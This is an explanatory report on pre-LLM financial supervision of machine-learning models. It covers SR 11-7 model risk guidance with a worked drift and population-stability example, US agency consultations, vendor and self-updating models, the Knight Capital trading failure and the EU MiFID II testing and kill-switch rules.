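# How financial regulators and compliance lawyers framed machine learning risks before large language models

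## Financial supervision and learned models before 2022

Financial supervisors are public authorities that check that banks, insurers and trading firms can pay what they owe and that they treat customers and markets fairly. Between 2015 and 2021, supervisors in Europe, Asia and North America took up machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a model's rules to data instead of a person writing them. Banks had used simple versions of these *learned models* for decades, and by 2019 many used more complex ones to assess loans, flag suspicious payments and set insurance premiums. Supervisors, and the lawyers who advised these firms, therefore had to work out what could go wrong with such models some years before large language models (programs that generate text, such as ChatGPT) came into wide use.

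### Who supervises whom

Financial supervisors do two jobs. *Prudential* supervision covers whether a firm stays sound, for example whether a bank could absorb heavy losses on its loans. *Conduct* supervision covers how a firm treats its customers and behaves in markets.

The United Kingdom splits financial supervision between two bodies, an arrangement known as "Twin Peaks". Under the Financial Conduct Authority and Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2019), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and some investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers, market integrity and competition. Both supervise large banks and insurers that sell with-profits policies, which are savings policies whose returns depend partly on the insurer's discretion. The FCA must check that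 the insurer uses this discretion fairly, while the PRA must ensure that generous payouts do not leave the insurer unable to meet its other obligations.

A learned model can raise conduct and prudential concerns at once. In *Humans keeping AI in check*, Prenio and Yong (2021) treated bias against a group of customers as a conduct problem that becomes a prudential one when it damages the firm's reputation or exposes the firm to losses. They also saw a prudential danger in a model that underprices a product on a wide scale or makes the same error about every new borrower.

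The United States divides the work among many more agencies. The Congressional Research Service, in *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), describes a system that Congress built piecemeal, mostly in response to crises. Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises companies that own banks and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which hold a federal charter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises the remaining state-chartered banks and insures deposits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, writes consumer protection rules for all banks, supervises those with more than $10 billion in assets, and covers mortgage companies, payday lenders and certain other nonbank firms. The Securities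 and Exchange Commission oversees stock exchanges, brokers and investment funds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees futures and most other derivatives. The states are the main regulators of insurance.

In the United States, a financial firm's supervisor usually depends on its charter, so two firms doing the same thing can face different scrutiny. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, interviewed lenders, regulators and consumer advocates for *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) and found that machine learning underwriting was better established among nonbank lenders than among banks. It attributed this partly to the nonbanks' newer digital platforms and partly to differences between the two groups in the nature and maturity of their risk management and oversight.

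No international body supervises ordinary banks in this way. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national authorities and the bodies that set international standards, but its decisions are not binding under its charter. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, serves central banks. It hosts the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, and the Financial Stability Institute, where Prenio and Yong worked. An international standard has legal force only when a country writes it into its own law or rules.

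### How a credit model learns

The simplest way to score a loan applicant doesn't use a learned model. In what Accion's *Credit Scoring Tool Guide* (2019) calls an expert score, people who know the business decide from experience which facts about a client matter and how much. They might give fifteen points for five years in the same job and subtract twenty for a missed payment, and the computer only adds up the points. If the score works badly, someone can find the rule responsible and change it.

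A learned credit model starts from old loans. The lender sorts them into "good" loans, which the borrowers repaid, and "bad" loans, which they did not, and gives the algorithm both the outcomes and what it knew about each borrower at the time. This is *supervised learning*, learning from examples that already carry the right answer. The usual method before machine learning became fashionable was logistic regression, which estimates

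probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of late payments, and each b is a weight. The algorithm looks for the weights that bring the estimated probabilities as close as possible to the outcomes of the old loans. The lender then tests the model on loans not used in the fitting. If the model does well, the lender uses it on new applicants and decides how much risk to accept and what interest rate to charge for that risk.

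Lenders often convert a fitted model into a table of points, so a scorecard isn't necessarily built by hand. In one method FinRegLab describes, an analyst divides each fact about applicants into bands and computes, for each band, the natural logarithm of its share of all good loans divided by its share of all bad loans. A band with 20% of the good loans and 10% of the bad ones gets ln 2, or about 0.69, and a band with equal shares gets zero. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each fact, and multiplying that weight by the band's logarithm gives the points. A rejected applicant can see fairly easily where they lost points.

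Logistic regression is a learned model in the broad sense that data determine its weights, but a person chooses the variables and the form of the equation. The methods that worried supervisors leave more of these choices to the algorithm. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* gives a small example of one such method, the decision tree. The tree classifies an applicant for a loan below $100,000 as low risk if they have fewer than five credit cards, but for a larger loan they must have fewer than three. Somebody with four cards is a low risk for a small loan and a high risk for a large one. An ordinary scorecard would count the four cards the same way in both cases, unless an analyst had thought of combining card count with loan size. A tree-building algorithm can find such combinations unaided, and a lender may average the predictions of many trees. The resulting model can be more accurate, but nobody can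 understand how it reaches a prediction just by reading it.

Reports disagreed about how much more accurate machine learning was than traditional credit scoring. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017), the Financial Stability Board considered it unproven that machine learning was better at all. Four years later FinRegLab cited several studies in its favour, but the gains varied considerably. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks good loans above bad ones, one method beat logistic regression by 18% on Greek commercial loans, while another gained only about 1% on US mortgages. Upstart, a lender assessing its own model, reported 75% fewer defaults than under the models of three large US banks.

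All these methods find correlations but cannot identify what causes a default. They also learn only from people who got a loan, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Lenders try to fill this gap with "reject inference", in which they use a model fitted to accepted applicants to estimate how the rejected ones would have behaved, then fit a new model to both groups. However, the estimates are still based only on loans to accepted applicants.

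Large language models are also learned models, but developers fit them to enormous collections of text, at first by having them predict the next word or piece of a word. The same model can then write a letter or a computer program. A credit model produces a single number that can later be checked against what happened, whereas a paragraph of advice has no single outcome to check it against. Financial firms already used programs that handled language before 2022, including customer chatbots and tools that scanned news for traders, but these did narrow jobs. When the Financial Stability Board returned to the subject in 2024, it listed summarising documents, retrieving information and generating code among the new uses. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2024), a BIS publication, attributes two new risks to generative AI: hallucination, where a model produces false statements that look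 plausible, and anthropomorphism, where people treat the program as if it were a person.

### What firms used the models for

The best snapshot of the period is *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), for which the Bank of England and the FCA sent questionnaires to 287 firms and received 106 responses. Two thirds of the respondents already used machine learning in live business, typically in two areas, and they expected the number of applications to more than double within three years. These figures probably overstate adoption. The sample leaned towards large firms, only 28% of the firms that the FCA approached replied, and the Bank suspected that some of the others did not reply because they had nothing to report.

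The most common uses of learned models were fraud detection and checks against money laundering. Card companies had used them for decades to look for fraudulent transactions, and banks now also used them to go through millions of documents when verifying customers' identities. This verification is part of *compliance*, the work of meeting legal obligations, and banks wanted to automate it partly because of new regulation.

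Lenders adopted machine learning for credit decisions later than for fraud detection. A fraud model typically flags a payment for review, whereas a credit model may determine whether a person gets a loan, a use that carries stricter legal requirements for the lender. Even so, by 2021 machine learning models were effectively deciding tens of thousands of US credit applications every week, according to FinRegLab, with adoption most advanced in credit cards and unsecured personal loans.

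In trading, firms used learned models to look for signals in market data, news and social media, and to decide how to route and time orders. Insurers used them to price each customer's risk more individually and to handle claims. A motor insurer could, for example, track how a customer drove and charge careful drivers less. The median insurer in the British survey had 7.5 live applications, compared with 5.5 for the median bank.

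### Laws, rules and weaker instruments

Statements from authorities range from commands to one official's opinion. A law passed by a legislature ranks highest. One example is the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A rule, or regulation, ranks below a law, and an agency writes it under powers that a law gives it. US agencies generally have to publish a draft and take comments before they issue a final rule, and they can punish a firm that breaks it.

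Guidance sets out what a supervisor expects or regards as good practice. The Federal Reserve Board (2021) confirmed in a formal rule that guidance lacks the force of law and that the agencies do not bring enforcement actions based on it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the other federal bank regulators adopted matching rules, all codifying a joint statement of September 2018. A bank would still be unwise to ignore guidance, because it shapes what examiners look at. SR 11-7, the 2011 US document on model risk, is guidance, yet FinRegLab counted model risk management among the requirements that lenders had to meet.

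Reports and discussion papers rank lower still. They are used to describe a problem or ask for views, and some do not commit the institution that publishes them. Papers from the Financial Stability Institute, for example, carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. A speech commits an authority least, though it may be the first sign of what a supervisor intends to do.

Almost none of what authorities published on machine learning before 2022 was legislation. Prenio and Yong sorted nineteen AI documents that applied to finance by type. Sixteen were principles, discussion papers or similar, and two were guidance. The only one listed as legislation was the European Commission's AI regulation of April 2021, which was still a proposal and covered every industry.

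Supervisors thought they already had most of the rules they needed. Requirements to validate models, document them and hold the board responsible applied whatever technique a model used. Prenio and Yong found that existing standards covered reliability, accountability, transparency, data privacy and reliance on outside suppliers. Fairness was the exception, because international banking standards did not address it directly and only some countries' consumer laws explicitly prohibited discrimination.

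Regulators also relied on existing rules partly because they knew little about how firms used machine learning. In 2017 the FSB had so little data on adoption that it called its own work "horizon-scanning", and the British authorities ran their survey to find out what firms were doing. The industry did not press for new law either. Firms told the Bank of England that regulation was not an unjustified barrier, but some wanted more guidance on how to apply existing rules. The preference for existing rules continued after this period, and in 2024 most financial authorities still had no AI regulations specific to financial institutions.

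### Evidence of influence

Financial supervisors proposed many things that later writers on AI also proposed, but this does not prove that the later writers got the ideas from them. This section therefore distinguishes two grades of evidence, *documented borrowing* and *resemblance*. Documented borrowing means that a later text cites or copies an earlier one, or that an author or adviser brought the idea from the earlier text to the later one. Resemblance means that two texts propose the same thing but no one has shown a link.

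The Bank of England's 2019 definition of artificial intelligence is a documented borrowing from the FSB's 2017 definition, which it follows almost word for word and cites in a footnote. Prenio and Yong noted a resemblance between Singapore's principles, which tell firms to let customers challenge decisions made with AI, and the right of US consumers to have mistakes in their credit reports corrected, but they offered no evidence that one came from the other. The same test, whether there is evidence of borrowing, applies to every claim of influence on the governance of frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

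The main documents and events, in order of date, are these:

| Date | Document or event |
|---|---|
| April 2011 | Federal Reserve and OCC issue SR 11-7 |
| November 2017 | Financial Stability Board report on AI and machine learning |
| January 2018 | EU trading rules known as MiFID II take effect |
| November 2018 | Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles |
| July 2019 | Netherlands Bank's principles |
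| October 2019 | Bank of England and FCA survey report |
| November 2019 | New York's financial regulator opens the Apple Card investigation |
| June 2020 | Discussion paper by the French supervisor, ACPR |
| March 2021 | New York's regulator publishes its Apple Card findings; US agencies request information on AI |
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| June 2021 | Principles from the German supervisor, BaFin, and from the EU insurance authority, EIOPA |
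| August 2021 | Prenio and Yong publish their survey of supervisors' expectations |
| April 2026 | SR 26-2 replaces SR 11-7 |

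## US model risk guidance applied to machine learning

US bank supervisors already had detailed guidance on models when they began to consider machine learning. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), or SR 11-7, is a 21-page document on how banks should build, use and check their models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The Bank Policy Institute (2020), a trade group for large banks, pointed out that the guidance does not mention AI. Much of the American debate about machine learning in banking was therefore about how far guidance written for older techniques could apply to it.

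### What the 2011 guidance covers

The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. Expert judgement can supply some or all of the inputs, as long as the output is quantitative. A machine-learned credit model clearly meets this definition, and a hand-built expert score probably does too.

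The agencies traced model risk to two sources, error and misuse. Errors can enter at any point from design to coding, through a bad sample, a mathematical shortcut or a faulty data feed. Misuse means relying on a sound model for a purpose or population it doesn't suit. A bank might knowingly use a model fitted to car loans for credit cards. It can also misuse a model unintentionally, because its customers have changed since the model was developed. The agencies told banks to assess their models together as well as individually, since several models that share data or an assumption can fail at the same time.

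The agencies' main remedy was *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, enough technical skill and enough influence inside the bank. The agencies did not trust a model's users to do this, because managers are unlikely to dispute outputs that favor them and may conclude from good results that the risk is low. They therefore said that validation should generally be done by people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in whether it is found valid. They also suggested judging validators' influence by whether the bank has a record of changing models after they objected.

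Validation has three parts under the guidance, and the first, *conceptual soundness*, concerns the model's design. Validators read the documentation, question the choice of variables and check that the data resemble the bank's own customers. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply, and try extreme values to find where the model stops working.

*Ongoing monitoring* begins when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also compare the model's output with that of other models and count overrides, cases in which an employee overrules the model. If employees overrule the model often, or their decisions turn out better than its own, it probably needs rebuilding.

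*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's forecasts with what happened. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses a period the developers did not use to build the model. The agencies expected banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate any material change. If validators find serious faults, the bank should reject the model or use it only under tight limits.

The bank also keeps an inventory of all models in use, under development or recently retired. Each entry lists the model's purpose, inputs, any restrictions on use, the people responsible, past and planned validation dates, and how long the model should remain valid. The business unit that uses a model owns it and is responsible for its performance. Risk control staff can restrict its use, and internal auditors check that the whole arrangement works but do not repeat the validation.

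### A worked example

Suppose a bank fits a model made of many decision trees to 80,000 personal loans from 2016 and 2017 and sets aside another 20,000 loans from the same years for testing. The model forecasts each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a validator sorts the borrowers into three bands by that forecast. All the figures here are invented.

| Risk band | Forecast default rate | Share of borrowers, 2016–17 | Share of borrowers, 2019 | Actual default rate, 2019 |
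|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12% | 20% | 35% | 16% |
| Middle | 4% | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Low | 1% | 20% | 15% | 1% |

The bank expects 5% of the loans it set aside to default (0.20 × 12% + 0.60 × 4% + 0.20 × 1%), or 1,000 loans, and it finds that 1,020 did. If borrowers default independently of one another, the count would usually fall within about 60 of an accurate forecast, so the model passes.

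This is weaker evidence than it looks because the test loans come from the same years as the loans used for fitting. Both sets of borrowers came through the same advertising and lived through the same economy. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote that such tests are an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing. The validator then turns to 10,000 loans that the bank made in 2019. The model forecasts 635 defaults, with a normal range of about 47 either way, but 825 borrowers default.

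The bank now lends to riskier people, which by itself raises the expected default rate from 5% to 6.35%, and the model accounts for this increase. But borrowers in the high and middle bands also default more often than the model predicted, which brings the actual rate to 8.25%. The model still ranks the bands in the right order, so it can distinguish better risks from worse ones, but its estimates of how often borrowers default are no longer accurate.

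The bank learns this only in 2020, once the loans are a year old. To get an earlier warning, many lenders compute a *population stability index*, which compares the share of borrowers in each band now (actual) with the share when the model was built (expected):

index = sum over bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

For the shares in the table:

- High: (0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084
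- Middle: (0.50 − 0.60) × ln(0.50/0.60) = 0.018
- Low: (0.15 − 0.20) × ln(0.15/0.20) = 0.014

The total, before rounding, is about 0.117. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher is serious. SR 11-7 leaves the choice of thresholds to the bank. The total also depends on how many bands the analyst uses.

The index is also crude because it doesn't show whether borrowers have become riskier or safer. It would still have been 0.117 if the shares had moved towards safe borrowers, to 15% high risk, 50% middle and 35% low. And because it measures only who is borrowing, it would have had the same value if every forecast for 2019 had come true.

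The validator first looks for the cause, which may be as mundane as a credit bureau changing how it codes missing information. If the data feeds are fine, the validator computes the same index for each input to see which ones shifted. Perhaps loan size and recent credit applications shifted most, and the lending team mentions that the bank began advertising on a price comparison website in late 2018. In that case, the bank is using its model on people unlike those it was trained on, which is misuse in the sense of the 2011 guidance even though nobody intended it.

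The validator can then check how many of the new borrowers missed a payment in their first three months. If the number is high, the bank might cap loans in the high band or send them to a human underwriter while it waits for the full results. Once those arrive, it can raise the model's forecasts and keep its ranking, or fit a new model. Someone independent should review either change, and the bank should compare the old and new versions against real outcomes before it switches.

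### Brainard's two speeches

In November 2018 Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, addressed whether the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, applied to AI. In her speech *What Are We Learning about Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services?* (Brainard 2018), she described existing regulation as a good place to start and treated AI as one of the complex algorithms that SR 11-7 covered. Her footnote to this passage also cites a newspaper article by the lawyer Andrew Burt. Brainard spoke for herself and not for the Board. In 2020 the Bank Policy Institute, a bank trade group, wrote that the guidance did not mention AI, but cited her speech as evidence that a Federal Reserve official thought it applied.

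Brainard accepted that banks might use models that nobody could explain. She pointed out that SR 11-7 already allowed for models whose workings a bank could not fully see, such as those that vendors keep secret. If reviewers could not fully evaluate a model, they could recommend using it more cautiously or adding other controls, such as a "circuit-breaker" to limit the damage. She wanted these controls to cover how a bank used the model as well as how it was built. Scrutiny would be greatest for major decisions and for models that could materially affect consumers, legal compliance or the bank's soundness.

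Brainard was also worried about fraudsters. Most phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, still followed a standard form in 2018, probably because it cost too much to write a different one for each victim. She expected AI to make personalized emails affordable. A criminal with stolen personal data and free AI tools might send millions of people a message that contained their own bank's logo, their account number and their past transactions. She thought banks would probably need equally adaptable tools to catch such attacks, and would have to accept some opacity in those tools.

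This danger differs in kind from those in SR 11-7, where misuse means that a bank misapplies its own model. Brainard's phisher uses a model as intended, and the bank cannot validate it. She answered that AI might be the best defence against AI, and did not propose any check on the people who make or publish the tools.

In *Supporting Responsible Use of AI and Equitable Outcomes in Financial Services* (January 2021), Brainard gave two reasons for the opacity of machine learning models. An algorithm builds them, and some use interactions among variables that people would not have found on their own.

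She argued that what counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking and what the model does. A developer may be satisfied with mathematics that would be useless to a compliance officer. Lenders must by law give rejected borrowers the reasons, in a document called an adverse action notice. A bank's managers need to know that a model that forecasts the bank's cash needs will not suddenly become erratic. A bank can tolerate more opacity in a "challenger" model, which only prompts staff to question the main model, than in one that triggers decisions automatically.

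Brainard then distinguished models that people can inspect directly from those they can only probe from outside. For the latter, researchers had developed *post hoc* methods, which involve varying the inputs, observing how the output changes and building a simpler model that approximates the original. She warned that the resulting explanations may be inaccurate. She left banks to work out when such explanations were enough and when they needed a model that people could inspect directly. She also said the agencies might soon ask the public for views.

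Brainard also said in this speech that even an accurate explanation does not show that a model is reliable, a point that seems to have received less attention than it deserves. Because finance goes through booms and busts, she advised against basing highly consequential decisions entirely on models that have not been tested over time or on data with a short history, however large the dataset.

### The 2021 request for information

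On 31 March 2021 the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the National Credit Union Administration published a *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register. The agencies considered many of the risks of AI familiar, including cyberattacks and dependence on suppliers. Three areas seemed harder: explainability, the heavier use of data, and *dynamic updating*, in which a model keeps changing itself after the bank starts using it.

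The agencies asked seventeen questions, including whether they should clarify any of their existing rules. They extended the comment deadline by a month, to 1 July. The FDIC lists 49 comments, from banks, software companies, consumer groups, two members of Congress and Germany's financial regulator, BaFin.

The Bank Policy Institute (2021) argued that SR 11-7 was flexible enough to deal with AI, which it called "a technology like any other". It said that new rules for AI would only get in the way, and that examiners should not treat a model more harshly because it was labeled AI. It also wanted the agencies to hold nonbank lenders to the same standards as banks, since those lenders had to obey fair lending law but did not have to follow the model risk guidance.

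Upstart (2021), which supplies its credit model to banks and credit unions, wanted the agencies to revise the guidance. It argued that the guidance, written in 2011, predated modern AI and left banks unsure what examiners would accept. It wanted examiners to judge a complex model largely as a whole rather than variable by variable. Upstart also quoted earlier work by the Bank Policy Institute, which had found that regulators did not consistently give banks the promised flexibility when a vendor had developed the AI model.

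Consumer advocates also asked for more guidance, for a different reason. Williamson, Battle and colleagues, attorneys at the National Consumer Law Center, objected that companies often guard their models closely, so outsiders cannot easily assess the effect on legally protected groups. They urged the agencies to adopt a robust process for analysing fair lending and consumer protection risks.

These positions followed the respondents' interests fairly closely, though that is no reason to dismiss either argument. Large banks had already paid for model risk departments and saw competitors operate without them. Upstart needed small banks to feel safe buying its product. The banks' satisfaction with SR 11-7 did not last. In a later letter to the White House science office, the Bank Policy Institute described outdated supervisory frameworks, especially SR 11-7, as ill-suited to modern AI, according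 to *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* on the regulatory news site FindKnowDo.

Upstart had suggested that the agencies could help quickly by writing guidance for examiners. In August 2021 the OCC published *Model Risk Management*, a booklet for its examiners in the Comptroller's Handbook. The booklet built on the 2011 principles and covered AI, including explainability.

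### Models from a vendor

Brainard expected the vast majority of the banks that the Federal Reserve supervised to need outside suppliers for AI. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were already responsible for validating their own use of models they bought.

The bank should ask the vendor how the model works, what testing shows and where the product may fail. If the vendor will not reveal the code, the bank has to rely more on changing the inputs and observing the effect, and on comparing the results with those of other models. It should also track the model's performance on its own customers. It needs a plan in case the vendor goes out of business or withdraws the product, which is one reason the agencies wanted banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible.

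AI made each of these steps harder. The Bank Policy Institute reported that some vendors supplied only the model's output, or too little monitoring data for the bank to evaluate the model. Some products also contained models from another company, which the bank might know very little about. The group responded that there were now many AI vendors, so a bank could choose one that was willing to share information and could require testing and explanations in the contract.

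A large bank can bargain like that, but a community bank probably can't, and it may have nobody able to assess what it receives. Upstart's model used more than 1,000 variables and was trained on 10.5 million repayment events. The company argued that a bank should have to understand the categories of variables, the techniques and the main performance measures, but not the code, just as banks had never needed the code behind commercial credit scores. It also supported an FDIC idea for voluntary certification, under which a bank could rely on an outside check of the vendor's model.

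Certification would save hundreds of small banks from repeating the same technical work, but it would cover only part of the review described in SR 11-7. A certifier can establish that a model works on the vendor's data, but a bank in rural Ohio would still have to check whether the model suits its own borrowers. Checks by individual banks also don't show how many other banks depend on the same supplier.

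### Conceptual soundness without a theory

According to SR 11-7, a model's design, theory and logic should be well documented and generally supported by published research and sound industry practice. This is easy enough to apply to a scorecard, because an analyst chose each variable and can defend it, for example on the grounds that people who have missed payments before are more likely to miss them again. It is harder to apply to a model made of hundreds of decision trees, which has no such list of reasons.

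One solution is to ask developers for a different kind of theory. They may be unable to explain why borrowers with four credit cards default on large loans, but they can explain why their algorithm suits the problem and why the data are relevant. In their request for information, the FDIC and the other agencies defined conceptual soundness broadly enough to allow this reading. Their definition covered not only the quality of the theory but also the quality of the design, methodology, data and testing, as well as confirmation that the approach suits its intended use.

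The Bank Policy Institute wrote that the evaluation of any model, AI or not, relies most on an intuitive understanding of whether the methods fit the business problem. Developers also had to explain the intuition behind each variable they selected. Post hoc methods could then help check the finished model against what the bank knew about its business.

Upstart used one of these methods, called SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the variables behind it. SHAP estimates how much each variable adds to the prediction, averaged over the different orders in which the variables could be introduced. If the model gives an applicant a 14% chance of default when the average is 5%, SHAP might attribute six points of the nine-point gap to missed payments, four to the size of the loan and minus one to a long spell in the same job. A validator who saw four points attributed to an absurd variable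 would know what to investigate.

SHAP shows which inputs a model responded to, but not why the pattern should hold next year. Suppose that in 2016 and 2017 most people who applied for credit at several lenders were careful shoppers looking for a lower rate, and the model learned to treat multiple applications as a good sign. By 2019, most people who applied at several lenders were short of money. SHAP would have accurately shown in both periods that the model favored multiple applications. An analyst who had to justify that variable at the start might have asked who these applicants were, though it is also easy to invent a plausible explanation for almost any correlation after seeing it.

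The main difficulty, which the agencies described in their request, is that managers who lack insight into how a model works in general may be unable to judge with confidence how it will behave in unforeseen circumstances. Outcomes analysis can't solve this problem because it covers only conditions that have already occurred.

The defenders replied that traditional models are not always intelligible either. Upstart noted that even a simple regression can give a variable an influence that is hard to rationalise. The defenders also argued that a bank should compare an opaque model with whatever it would replace. The Bank Policy Institute gave the example of an algorithm that detects cancer more accurately than doctors but cannot produce a specific reason for its results, and thought ignoring those results would be a loss. The group also wrote that when a model affects customers and is too complex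 for them or regulators to understand, banks may choose not to use it.

The first two replies are fair, but they concern average performance, and the agencies were worried about unusual conditions. A cancer detector can be checked against thousands of biopsies in a year, and tumours change little with the economy. A credit model built during a long expansion may have no recession in its data. In the last reply, the defenders effectively conceded that conceptual soundness still limited what banks could do. The agencies later moved towards the defenders' position. In the 2026 replacement for SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, they accepted that for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory.

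### Models that keep changing

SR 11-7 also assumes that a model stays the same between approved changes. Only approved people may alter the code, the bank logs every change, and a material change requires a new validation. A model that refits itself every night changes without anyone deciding to change it. The agencies recognized in 2021 that an independent review of such a model could soon be out of date, and that the limits chosen to monitor its performance could stop being meaningful.

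A bank that refits its loan model often may also replace a version before it can fully back-test it. If the bank counts defaults over a year and refits the model every month, it will be on its thirteenth version before it has full results for the loans that the first version approved. Early signs such as missed first payments help, but the 2011 guidance states that they complement back-testing and do not replace it.

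Upstart saw frequent updating as an advantage because a model that isn't updated becomes outdated when the economy changes. It reported that payment problems among its borrowers had risen only half as much during the COVID-19 pandemic as the industry standard, and attributed much of this to its model's ability to take in unemployment data and economic forecasts quickly. This was the company's own comparison, and it does not separate the effect of updating from other differences between Upstart's loans and the rest of the industry's. The general point is still sound, and the agencies themselves noted that a model that does not update can also fail when conditions change, as the invented bank's model did in 2019.

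Upstart admitted that frequent updates might leave each version tested on only a few new cases. It claimed to solve this fully with cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to one part of the past data and tests it on another. That claim is too strong, because cross-validation is a more thorough form of the test that the invented model passed before it went wrong.

The Bank Policy Institute described a more convincing approach, in which banks validate the updating procedure and keep each update within set bounds. Developers state in advance when the model will refit, on what data and with which techniques, and validators review that plan. They may simulate how far the model is likely to drift and set an alert threshold. Staff periodically test for unreported changes, and the bank can restore an earlier approved version. The group conceded that banks found it hard to decide how large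 a change requires a new validation.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that model risk management since SR 11-7 has assumed that a validated model behaves stably from one review to the next, and that continuous retraining breaks this assumption by design. This is somewhat unfair to the 2011 text, which calls for monitoring throughout a model's life and for reviews more often than yearly where necessary. The criticism applies better to a bank that treats validation as a report to file once a year. But SR 11-7 also requires a bank to establish that a model's design is sound, and monitoring shows only whether its results are still acceptable.

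US banks had little occasion to test the guidance on self-updating models. The Bank Policy Institute wrote in 2021 that its members mainly used such models for low-risk purposes, such as choosing which web page to show a customer, and did not use them in deciding whether to grant credit.

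## Trading algorithms, pre-launch tests and kill switches

A faulty trading program can do damage before anyone has worked out which program is at fault, whereas a bank usually has time to discuss a fault in its credit model because loans go bad over months. Regulators therefore wrote separate rules for *algorithmic trading*, in which a computer decides what to buy or sell, or when and where to send orders, with little or no human involvement. The rules cover both hand-written programs and learned models.

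### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of old software it had meant to delete. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault lay in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the router without checking whether Power Peg would still work.

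In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10%, while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

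Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

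The SEC concentrated on the controls that Knight lacked. Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic stop tied to that limit could have triggered almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on someone watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

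Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule, which since 2011 had required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm's compliance department had reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they were sufficient. The reviewers had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself failed.

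Knight's router was not a learned model. The new code was sound, so even a thorough test of it might have found nothing wrong. A cap on the orders the router could send would have limited the loss even if nobody at Knight remembered that Power Peg existed.

### Tests, limits and stops in Europe

The European Union's main rules on trading programs took effect in January 2018 as part of MiFID II, a broad revision of its financial markets law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a binding technical standard, sets out the details. Many of its articles deal with failures like Knight's, though its recitals do not mention the firm.

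A firm must test a trading program away from its live systems before launching it. The tests must ensure that the program does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm also checks that the program communicates properly with the exchange. Someone chosen by senior management must authorize the launch, and a designated person must review any material change to the live systems beforehand. Once a year, the firm tests its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months.

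Even after a program passes these tests, the firm sets limits before it starts trading. These cover how many instruments the program may trade, how many exchanges it may use, what orders it may send and how large its total position may be. For instance, the firm might allow a new program to trade only five stocks on one exchange, with no order above €10,000, and raise the limits later if all goes well.

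Other controls apply while the program runs. Automatic filters block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and cap the number of messages. A "throttle" counts how many times a strategy has traded and disables it after a set number, until a designated employee switches it back on. This control best fits the Knight case, because Power Peg's only fault was that it kept trading when it should have stopped. The trader in charge and an independent risk team also monitor trading in real time, with alerts that must appear within five seconds.

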